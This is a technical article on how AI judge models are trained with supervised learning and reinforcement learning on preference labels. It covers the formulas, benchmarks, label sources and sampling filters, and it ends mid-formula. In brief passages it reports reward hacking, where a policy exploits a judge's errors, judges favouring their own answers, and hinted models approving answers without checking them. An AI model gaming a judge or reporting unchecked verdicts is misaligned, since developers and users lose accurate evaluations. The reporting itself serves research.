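# Training AI judges with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning on human preference comparisons

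## What a judge model is and how it is trained

A judge is a language model that evaluates the output of other language models. It usually receives a user's request with two answers and chooses the better one. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to select the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward when they train a new model. At first they prompted a general-purpose model to judge without training it for the task (an untuned judge). Many now train a model specifically to judge, often first with supervised learning on written judgements and then with reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its choices match recorded ones.

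Judges exist because people cannot read everything that language models write. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly" and looked for a substitute. Ordinary software can grade answers that have a checkable form, by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. It cannot grade an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which one prompt in Zheng and colleagues' test set requests. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer, which is of little use when many differently worded answers would be good.

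### Input and output

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the judge's task as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Q is the request, and R₁ and R₂ are the two answers. V is the verdict, the judge's final choice between them. C is the rationale, which consists of the criteria, checks and comparisons that the judge writes before its verdict. Singh and colleagues treat the rationale as optional. A generative judge is a model that writes its verdict as text, with or without a rationale.

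Judge prompts vary a good deal. The one in Singh and colleagues' experiments tells the model to put correctness first, ignore style and length, and end with A or B. The much more demanding prompt in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model classify the request first. For a mathematical or coding problem, the model must solve the problem itself before comparing the two answers. For ordinary conversation, it must write a weighted list of criteria and compare the answers against that list.

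An invented example will serve here. A user pastes in a notice from a town council and asks for a one-sentence summary of under 15 words. Two answers come back:

- Answer A: "The town council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs from the start of June until September."
- Answer B: "The town council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs."

Answer A is accurate but has 19 words. Answer B has 12 words but omits the dates. A human annotator prefers B because A exceeds the word limit, and the record of that choice is a preference label. A good judge would count the words, weigh the missing dates against the exceeded limit, and choose B. A judge that gives too much weight to completeness would wrongly choose A.

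Real test items look much like this. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested its judges on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs. One request in the set is for a one-sentence summary of a dialogue in fewer than 15 words. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. The trained judge chose the answer with two, explaining that the user had asked for two. The untuned model's rationale credited the other answer with a "more comprehensive list".

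All of these judges work pairwise, comparing two answers at a time. A pointwise judge grades one answer at a time, for instance from 0 to 10. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), adds a listwise format for more than two answers at once. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since ten answers need ten grades but 45 comparisons. They also note that grades can miss a small difference between two good answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. An advantage of pointwise judging is that the order of the answers cannot affect it, because the model never sees them side by side. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge from pairwise labels alone, rewarding it whenever the preferred answer received the higher grade. Pairwise judging is still the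 dominant format, according to Singh and colleagues.

### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

An older kind of evaluator writes no text at all. A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Its builders take a language model and fit it with a final layer that outputs one value in place of the next word, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, explain. They then train it on preference labels with a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

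P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and equal scores give 0.5. Suppose a reward model gives the long summary r_A = 0.4 and the short one r_B = 1.2. The difference r_A − r_B is −0.8, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick the long summary with a probability of about 0.31.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The annotator chose B, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.17 and the correction to the model would be larger. Predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to both does not change them. Because this leaves the zero point arbitrary, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human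 feedback*, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

Giving each answer a single score also limits the preferences a model can represent. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. Mahan and colleagues see an advantage in generative judges because they model the preference between two answers directly, without scoring each one. Chen and colleagues write that scalar models are often effective but opaque, since they give no reasons that anyone could inspect. They also criticise earlier generative judges, whose reasoning they call "often superficial". Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) observe in *JudgeBench* that the two lines of work are now converging, because a judge's verdicts can serve as a reward just as a score can.

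### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to imitate example judgements. For the summary example, the training data would contain the request, both answers, and a finished judgement. A stronger model might have written that judgement, counting A's words, noting the dates missing from B, and choosing B. Training adjusts the judge's parameters to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the judgement more probable, so the judge learns to imitate any weak reasons along with the good ones.

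In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgements, usually several for the same pair. Training rewards those that end in the labelled verdict, which makes them more probable. Whitehouse and colleagues give 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while Chen and colleagues give 1 and −1. Nobody has to write rationales for the judge to copy, but because the reward depends only on the verdict, a judgement that reaches the correct verdict by miscounting words receives the same reward as one that counts correctly. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that every token receives the same credit, whether it names a criterion or fills out a sentence.

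Chen and colleagues use both methods in sequence. They had a stronger model (they name OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) write rationales supporting the labelled answer, and trained their judge to reproduce about 8,700 of them. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning on preference labels.

When a judge is trained, reinforcement learning changes the evaluator itself, and the answers it evaluates are fixed data. This differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which trains the policy, the model that produces the answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarizing Reddit posts, for example, people compared pairs of summaries, and a scalar reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained a separate policy to write summaries that scored highly, while the reward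 model only provided the scores.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Reinforcement learning of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model that changes | The policy | The judge |
| What it reads | A request | A request and two finished answers |
| What it writes | An answer | A verdict, usually after a rationale |
| Source of the reward | The reward model's score for the answer | A match between the verdict and the preference label |

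The word "policy" can cause confusion because specialists in reinforcement learning use it for any model under training. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their reward model "as if it is a policy model", and *FairJudge* (2026) describes judging as a "conditional decision policy". Once trained, a judge can also replace the scalar reward model in RLHF. In one set-up in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the policy writes a group of answers to one request, the judge compares them, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. A policy trained this way may find and exploit the judge's errors, a problem called reward hacking.

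### From reward models to reasoning judges

Scalar reward models came first, as part of RLHF, and Stiennon and colleagues were using one to score summaries by 2020. Prompted judges spread from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Other groups soon fine-tuned smaller models as judges, including PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J in 2023 and Prometheus 2 in 2024. Tan and colleagues note that such judges learned from either crowdsourced human preferences or GPT-4's judgements.

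Later recipes replaced the imitation stage or added to it. One judge, included in an overview in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), was trained on 680,000 preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse outputs. In 2025 *J1* and *RM-R1* applied the approach of DeepSeek-R1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. By September 2026 Hong and colleagues were calling reinforcement learning on the correctness of the verdict "the dominant approach". Researchers still train scalar models, however. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports training both kinds from the same 8-billion-parameter model, on about 39,000 pairs of legal answers whose labels came from reference solutions.

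### Measuring a judge

The basic measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the preference label. Random guessing scores 50%. Accuracy measures agreement with the people or models that labeled the pairs, and their labels contain mistakes and disagreements.

Judge models can have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of the order in which the two appear. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were close in quality, and then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. An early version of Anthropic's Claude did so in 23.8%, and favoured whichever answer came first in 75%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but it shows how misleading a verdict can be when the judge sees a pair in only one order.

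Position-consistent accuracy deals with this by asking for the right verdict twice. Singh and colleagues define it, for a set P of labelled pairs, as

(1/|P|) × the number of pairs x in P for which V(x) and V(x̄) are both correct

where x̄ is the same pair in reverse order. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% on plain accuracy, if the better answer comes first half the time, and 0% on this measure. One that tosses a fresh coin for each reading scores 25%. The two measures therefore need different yardsticks. Whitehouse and colleagues report 69.5% for an untuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, where they showed each pair in one order, and 32.3% on JudgeBench, where they required both. The second figure looks worse than chance, but it is above the 25% that independent guessing would earn.

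Four benchmarks account for much of the evidence on trained judges:

- RewardBench tests chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning, on 2,985 pairs with human-verified preferred answers.
- PPE, from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tests agreement with 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, and separately tests whether a judge prefers answers that a program has found correct.
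- RM-Bench, from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tests whether a model notices small errors of substance when length and formatting vary.
- JudgeBench tests 350 hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one.

RewardBench is the easiest of these benchmarks to saturate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor built from new human-written prompts, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

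An item from RM-Bench shows how fine the distinctions can be. One answer correctly explains Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and a second is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues tried scored them 4.48 and 4.47 respectively, which is a 50.2% preference for the correct answer under the Bradley-Terry formula. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than both.

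## Where preference labels come from and how reliable they are

The meaning of a judge's accuracy depends on how the preference labels were produced. Some labels record the choices of several paid annotators who followed written rules. Many of the largest collections use cheaper sources, such as upvotes, citation counts or another model's verdicts.

### How annotators compare two answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes in unusual detail how its preference labels were collected. An outside vendor, Scale AI, gave each pair of answers to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator first graded both answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said either that one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid. Wang and colleagues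 did not allow ties because they wanted to discourage noncommittal ratings and make annotators look for small differences. Annotators also wrote a justification for each choice, which later served as training text for one type of judge.

The instructions ranked following the user's request first, factual correctness second and presentation last. Annotators were to search the internet when unsure of a fact. They were to choose "slightly better" when the answers did not differ in correctness or in following the request, and "much better" in cases such as one correct answer and one incorrect. If two answers seemed otherwise equal, they were to prefer the shorter one. In the earlier council notice example, these rules favour the 12-word summary because the word limit is part of the request, which ranks above correctness. The missing dates are a matter of completeness, which the instructions include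 under correctness. Instructions with different priorities could reverse the label.

Wang and colleagues placed annotators' choices on a scale from −3 to 3, then averaged the three closest choices for each pair and rounded the result to get the final label. They discarded the 10% of pairs in which those three choices spanned more than two points, as −1, 2 and 3 do. They also excluded the 22% of remaining pairs with a final label of zero, which left 7,118. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.878 after filtering. The higher figure covers only the choices they kept, so it is a poor measure of how often people agree when they first read two answers.

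The larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to compare answers in science and engineering, work experience for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. They could search the web but could not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words.

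In the new data, the strength of preferences also differed between vendors. Scale AI's annotators, who handled everything in English, mostly recorded clear preferences. Annotators from a second firm, Translated, handled the other languages and recorded clear preferences less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual requests were easier, so the answers were closer in quality. If training is the reason, the recorded strength of a preference depends partly on which vendor managed the annotators.

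### Votes, citations, planted errors and model verdicts

The human votes in the PPE benchmark come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who type their own requests and vote on the answers. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons and removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations. They drew the benchmark's votes, cast by 6,120 people, from the rest. They exclude ties when computing accuracy, which probably explains why Whitehouse and colleagues count only 10,200 pairs in the benchmark.

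A vote records the satisfaction of the person who made the request, who knows best what it meant. But each label is one person's opinion, and nobody asks voters to check facts or explain their choices. Frick and colleagues rely on the number of voters to even out individual quirks, which works for an average over thousands of pairs but does not make any single label more reliable.

Upvotes are further from a direct comparison, since readers who vote for one story may never have seen the other. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from a shared prompt. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. They also kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was posted later, so that it had not won just by being visible for longer. The longer story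 won in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer test pairs.

When Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model without the length filter, it strongly favoured longer stories. Even after filtering, upvotes reflect the taste of one forum, and they noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline. To check the labels, they used a reward model trained on them to pick the best and worst of 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd workers in the US and UK preferred the story ranked best to the one ranked worst only 56.4% of the time. The model was trained on stories by people but tested on stories by language models, which may partly explain the low agreement.

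*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citation counts to build a still larger collection, SciJudgeBench, with 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. The two papers in each pair come from the same field and year, and the preferred one is the paper with significantly more citations. Tong and colleagues regard citations as the research community's verdict. The judge, however, receives only titles, abstracts and dates, and is prompted to pick the paper with the higher citation count. It is therefore forecasting attention, and researchers may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable or its method convenient. An expert who had read both papers closely might choose differently.

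Other researchers create the difference in quality themselves. Whitehouse and colleagues trained on 22,000 such pairs. For 17,000 real chatbot requests, a model distorted the request and answered the distorted version, producing a fluent answer to a slightly different question. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was a model's incorrect solution. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) used programs to alter medical answers, for example by changing a number in a clinical calculation or deleting part of a trial description. A scoring formula determined which version was better, and they trained on about 27,000 of these pairs.

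Labels based on planted errors are reliable about those errors, but they cover only the kinds that the builders thought of. Frick and colleagues object that artificially damaged answers misrepresent how errors look. A judge might learn to recognise the damage instead of weighing quality. This objection is weaker for Whitehouse and colleagues' mathematics pairs, where a model made the mistakes on its own.

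The remaining substitute is a stronger model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded answers from 0 to 9 to produce about 164,000 training examples. These labels are cheap and consistent, but a judge trained on them also learns the stronger model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues make this point in *HelpSteer3-Preference* about older datasets labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4 scored only 86% on RewardBench and tended to favour its own answers.

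*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's choices with human visitors' votes. In contests where both named a winner, they agreed on 2,298 and disagreed on 1,102, an agreement rate of 68%. Some of the disagreement may be due to visitors' errors, since they voted without instructions.

### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

When people disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every pair has a true majority view, meaning the answer that most people would prefer, and that each annotator's label matches it with probability q. If annotators err independently, two of them agree when both match the majority view or both miss it:

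P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Writing a for the observed rate of agreement and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, and they err independently and at the same rate, the probability q that each picks the majority view is about 0.82. A perfect judge, one that always picked the majority view, would match a single annotator's label 82% of the time. The mismatches on the other 18% of pairs would be errors in the labels.

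Noisy labels also make judges look more alike than they are. If a judge finds the majority view with probability p and an annotator does so with probability q, the judge's measured accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), because the judge is also marked correct when both make the same mistake. With q at 0.82, raising p from 80% to 90% lifts measured accuracy only from 69% to 76%. A majority vote among three annotators would be right about 91% of the time, which would raise the ceiling on measured accuracy to the same level.

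The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, but difficulty varies. If annotators are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%, they still agree 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but no judge can expect to score above 70%, because the label on every contested pair is a coin toss. If q varies between pairs without falling below one half, agreement of 70% implies a ceiling between 70% and 82%, and the usual figure is the top of that range.

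Annotators' errors are also correlated. People who share a habit, such as favoring long answers, agree more often without being more careful, which inflates the estimate of q. A judge that learns the same habit can score higher than one that always picks the better answer. HelpSteer2-Preference may contain a mild example, since its annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the order had influenced annotators or stronger models had supplied the second answer more often.

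The most doubtful assumption is that dissent is error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual annotations behind two collections, including pairs that the publishers had filtered out. Leaving aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent, annotators took opposite sides in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs to find the reasons, of which a pair could have several:

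| Reason for disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred length and detail | 44% | 38% |
| Formatting | 32% | 20% |
| Request open to several readings | 22% | 20% |
| Errors in an answer, which annotators missed or weighed differently | 24% | 14% |

Most of the disagreement is therefore a matter of taste or interpretation. A judge that sides with the minority on such a pair is marked wrong, even though more careful annotators would not have settled the disagreement.

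Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make the related criticism that agreement with majority labels can show that a model matches people, but not that it does better than they do. They propose testing whether the model's labels are at least as close to the group's as those of a randomly chosen annotator. The test needs as few as three annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

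The ceiling on agreement comes from human labels. If a stronger model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a judge trained on its verdicts can in principle approach 100% agreement with that model without agreeing with people any more often.

### Ties

The calculation above also leaves out ties, which are common when annotators can record them. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had experienced annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each of five criteria, the annotator chose one answer or a tie and wrote a reason. Each pair took an average of 12 minutes.

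| Criterion | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% |

The low rate of ties in overall quality suggests that people can usually pick a favourite even when the answers are equally safe and true. In 10.2% of pairs, annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion, so an overall preference sometimes depends on which criterion matters more to the annotator. The rate of ties in overall quality also varied by language, from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu. With only 15 annotators for all the languages, some of that variation may come from individual habits.

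A tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% of contests were draws. Draws were hardly more frequent between models with similar ratings, but they were 37% more likely on the requests GPT-4.1 graded as easiest and 35% more likely on those it graded as most objective. Easy questions often get two good answers, regardless of which models reply.

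Most studies of judges avoid ties. HelpSteer2-Preference forbade them and then discarded pairs whose preferences averaged zero, while PPE drops ties from its accuracy score. Hong and colleagues note that a judge's possible verdicts can include a tie or a degree of preference, but many training sets offer only two verdicts. Accuracy on the remaining pairs measures how well a judge performs when a person had a preference, but not whether it would recognise two equally good answers. Prompted judges seem poor at this. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, GPT-4.1 declared ties on only 4.25% of single-turn requests.

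### Preferences that people cannot put into criteria

Labels can be consistent but hard to explain. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's shared preference can be captured in written criteria. They gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from software to humour. Their 42 tasks include predicting upvotes on WritingPrompts stories and citations of conference papers, the kinds of label used in LitBench and SciJudgeBench.

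Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors for each task. The first used only measurements that a program can make, such as the number of software tests that a code change repairs. The second added criteria written in words, which a language model scored. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and their labels, with the criterion scores as additional input. If the third does better, the labels contain a regularity that the criteria don't capture. The search for criteria might have been too short, so they also estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add. They removed features that predict popularity without reflecting quality, such as the time of day when something was posted.

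In code, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61–85%. Community votes were the hardest labels to put into words and expert selections were the easiest. The share left uncaptured tended to grow with the number of people involved. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that this remainder is tacit knowledge, meaning something people know but cannot state, because they have only ruled out several other explanations.

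On a task with a large gap, a judge's written rationale may leave out part of what decided the label. Fein and colleagues' story judges became less accurate when they wrote out reasons first, which is consistent with this. When labels come from a program or a planted error, there is much less for a rationale to leave out.

### Label origins in the main studies

Several judges learned from mixtures of datasets, which makes it harder to tell whose preferences they reflect. One common source is a collection of about 80,000 pairs that *Skywork-Reward* (2024) assembled from existing datasets on chat, safety and reasoning. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, people labelled some of those datasets and language models labelled others. *ReasonGRM* (2025) starts from a version of this collection. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) combines it with pairs labelled by GPT-4o, pairs of one correct and one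 incorrect answer, and pairs from Tülu 3, an open set of training data.

Only the two HelpSteer collections in the table below rest entirely on people who compared answers under written instructions.

| Origin of the labels | Study | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators, three to five per pair | Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 7,118 pairs |
| Paid annotators, many of them specialists | Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 40,476 pairs, including those that averaged out at zero |
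| Reddit upvotes | Fein and colleagues | 43,827 pairs |
| Citation counts | Tong and colleagues | 720,341 pairs |
| Answers to distorted requests; wrong solutions | Whitehouse and colleagues | 22,000 pairs |
| Programmed alterations and a scoring formula | de Oliveira and colleagues | About 27,000 pairs |
| Reference solutions to legal questions | *LegalRewardBench* | About 39,000 pairs |
| Grades from gpt-oss-120b | *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | About 164,000 examples |
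| Mixture of human and model labels | *ReasonGRM* | About 80,000 pairs at the start |
| Mixture of human and model labels, with correctness checks | *Reward Reasoning Model* | About 420,000 pairs |

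## How supervised learning teaches a model to write judgements

A preference label records which answer won, but not the text a judge should write before its verdict. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that training data for judges rarely includes reference rationales. Supervised fine-tuning needs a complete target to imitate, so developers either train on the verdict alone or get rationales from another source. Some have a stronger model write the rationales, while others sample many judgements and keep those that end in the labelled verdict.

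### The loss and a complete training record

The supervised loss measures how improbable the target text is under the judge's current parameters. For an input x and a target judgement made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, Chen and colleagues, in *RM-R1*, minimise

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the next token of the target, after the input and all the earlier tokens of the target. Suppose the target states that Answer A "has 19 words". If the judge gives the token "19" a probability of 0.2, that token adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss. If it gives the final "B" a probability of 0.9, that token adds only 0.11. The largest corrections come where the judge was furthest from the target.

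The record below is an invented example for the council notice, in the format that Chen and colleagues' prompt requires. The input does not count towards the loss. De Oliveira and colleagues also leave the prompt out of the loss when they train their medical judge, so that it learns to write judgements rather than requests.

| Part of the record | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Classify the request, write weighted criteria, compare the answers and end with A or B. | No |
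| Request | Summarise this notice in one sentence of under 15 words. (The notice follows.) | No |
| Answer A | The town council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs from the start of June until September. | No |
| Answer B | The town council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. | No |
| Type | Chat | Yes |
| Criteria | Word limit 50%, accuracy 30%, completeness 20%. The limit has the greatest weight because the user set it explicitly. | Yes |
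| Comparison | Answer A has 19 words and exceeds the limit. Answer B has 12 words. Both are accurate. Only Answer A gives the dates, but the limit matters more. | Yes |
| Verdict | B | Yes |

By the last row, the preceding text makes the verdict nearly certain, so "B" is easy to predict and adds almost nothing to the loss. Nearly all of the training signal comes from the rationale, which is also much longer than the verdict. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), where models give verdicts on evidence instead of comparing answers, targets with a rationale average 1,294 characters and bare verdicts average 71. A judge can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning the layout and phrasing of the targets, without getting any better at choosing between answers.

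### Training on bare verdicts

The simplest training target is the label itself. With two possible verdicts, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the labelled answer, as it is for a scalar reward model. Training on labels alone needs no teacher model, and all of the training signal is about the choice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses this kind of target to train judges that write no reasoning to predict gpt-oss-120b's grades directly. Its reasoning judges first learn to imitate that model's reasoning as well as its grades.

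Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on verdicts with and without rationales. After training on about 9,000 bare verdicts, the model averaged about 77% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the same examples with rationales gave an average of about 79%. Most of the difference came from RMB, where the score rose from 66.9% to 72.0%, while the RewardBench score hardly changed. Training on bare verdicts for the full set of about 72,000 pairs still gave an average of only about 77%.

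That result favours rationales, but it doesn't show why they helped. The judge may have improved because it wrote out its reasons, or because the rationales came from stronger models and carried some of those models' knowledge, which a one-letter label cannot do.

### Rationales from a stronger teacher

Distillation means training a model on text written by a stronger one, called the teacher. Early fine-tuned judges such as Auto-J and Prometheus learned this way, according to Xu and colleagues. So did JudgeLM, whose training set *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes as 100,000 comparisons with labels from GPT-4. *JudgeLRM* reports that the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4's labels on 81% of its own test set, but with people's labels on only 65% of PandaLM's test set. GPT-4 itself agreed with those people 66% of the time, so the small judge nearly matched its teacher.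 The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM reached 75%, which shows that a judge can surpass its teacher in agreement with people on a given test set.

For *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues used two teacher models in turn. They first gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same prompt the judge would receive. About 25% of its judgements reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat requests. They sent those cases to OpenAI's o3 with Claude's failed judgements and the correct verdicts, and o3 wrote corrected rationales that led to the correct verdicts. They chose this order because Claude did well on easier requests and took safety into account, while o3 did better on hard requests but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

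The resulting judgements, about 8,700 of them, are roughly 12% of Chen and colleagues' training data. The judge trained on them once, in batches of 128, which took fewer than 70 parameter updates. Chen and colleagues skipped this step for a second family of judges because those started from models that had already learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's output.

Telling the teacher the label guarantees a usable target for every pair, but the teacher then justifies a given verdict instead of reaching its own. If an annotator chose the worse answer by mistake, the teacher argues for that answer, and the judge learns to imitate the argument. The cases that went to o3 were mostly difficult chat requests, where people often disagree, so some of the verdicts counted as Claude's errors may have been reasonable.

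### How DeepSeek-GRM filters sampled judgements

In rejection sampling, a model writes several judgements of the same case without seeing the label, and the developers keep only those whose verdict matches the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used this method for the first stage of training DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. They call this stage a cold start, meaning that it prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

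DeepSeek-GRM writes a set of principles for the request, then a critique of the answers, and finally a separate score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Its training judgements came from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, so the stage is also a form of distillation. The labels came from a mixture of internal and public datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference and mathematics problems with known solutions. The filter worked as follows:

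1. DeepSeek-V2.5 judged each case three times.
2. Liu and colleagues dropped every judgement that did not give the labelled answer the highest score. A tie for first place counted as wrong.
3. If all three judgements were correct, they dropped the whole case as too easy.
4. In a separate pass, they added the label to the prompt as a hint and sampled one more judgement, which they dropped only if it was still wrong.

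For the council notice, suppose that the three judgements score A and B at 7 and 8, 8 and 6, and 7 and 7. The label is B, so only the first survives. More generally, if the model is right with probability p each time and the samples are independent, the chance that a case yields at least one unhinted training example is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

This is 75% for a case that the model gets right half the time (p = 0.5), 27% when p is 0.1 and about 14% when p is 0.95. The filter therefore concentrates training on cases of medium difficulty.

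Liu and colleagues added the hints because the model could rarely judge some cases correctly in a few attempts. Sampling more attempts is an alternative, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, for example, one attempt per case by Gemma-4-31B gave an acceptable result for 82.2% of 7,191 cases. Eight more attempts at each of the 1,283 failures, over 10,000 samples in all, produced acceptable results for only 245 of them.

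However, Liu and colleagues observed that a model given hints sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. In a mathematics problem, it might declare the hinted answer correct without checking the steps. Hints also bring back mislabelled pairs. If the label is wrong and the model consistently prefers the better answer, ordinary rejection sampling discards the pair, but with a hint the model may argue for the wrong label.

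Both the hinted and the unhinted samples still helped. After the supervised stage, the judge averaged 68.8% over its benchmarks, compared with 68.0% without the hinted samples, 67.4% without the unhinted ones and 66.1% without either. The average fell most, to 63.3%, without the general instructions and responses, which made up most of the training data (1.07 million examples, against 186,000 judgements). Liu and colleagues had started from a pretrained model with no chat training, so this stage also had to teach it to follow instructions.

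### Lucky guesses

A filter that checks only the verdict is weak when there are just two choices, because a judge that guesses is right half the time, whereas a model that guesses the answer to a mathematics problem is almost never right. With four samples per pair, pure guessing yields at least one correct verdict in 15 cases out of 16, and the rationale for that verdict enters the training data, however poor it is.

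*Judging the Justification* (2026) deals with this by grading the rationale as well. For each pair, GPT-4o writes three judgements and the much smaller Qwen3-8B writes five. Each judgement receives a total score of

(O + λQ) / (1 + λ), with 0 < λ < 1

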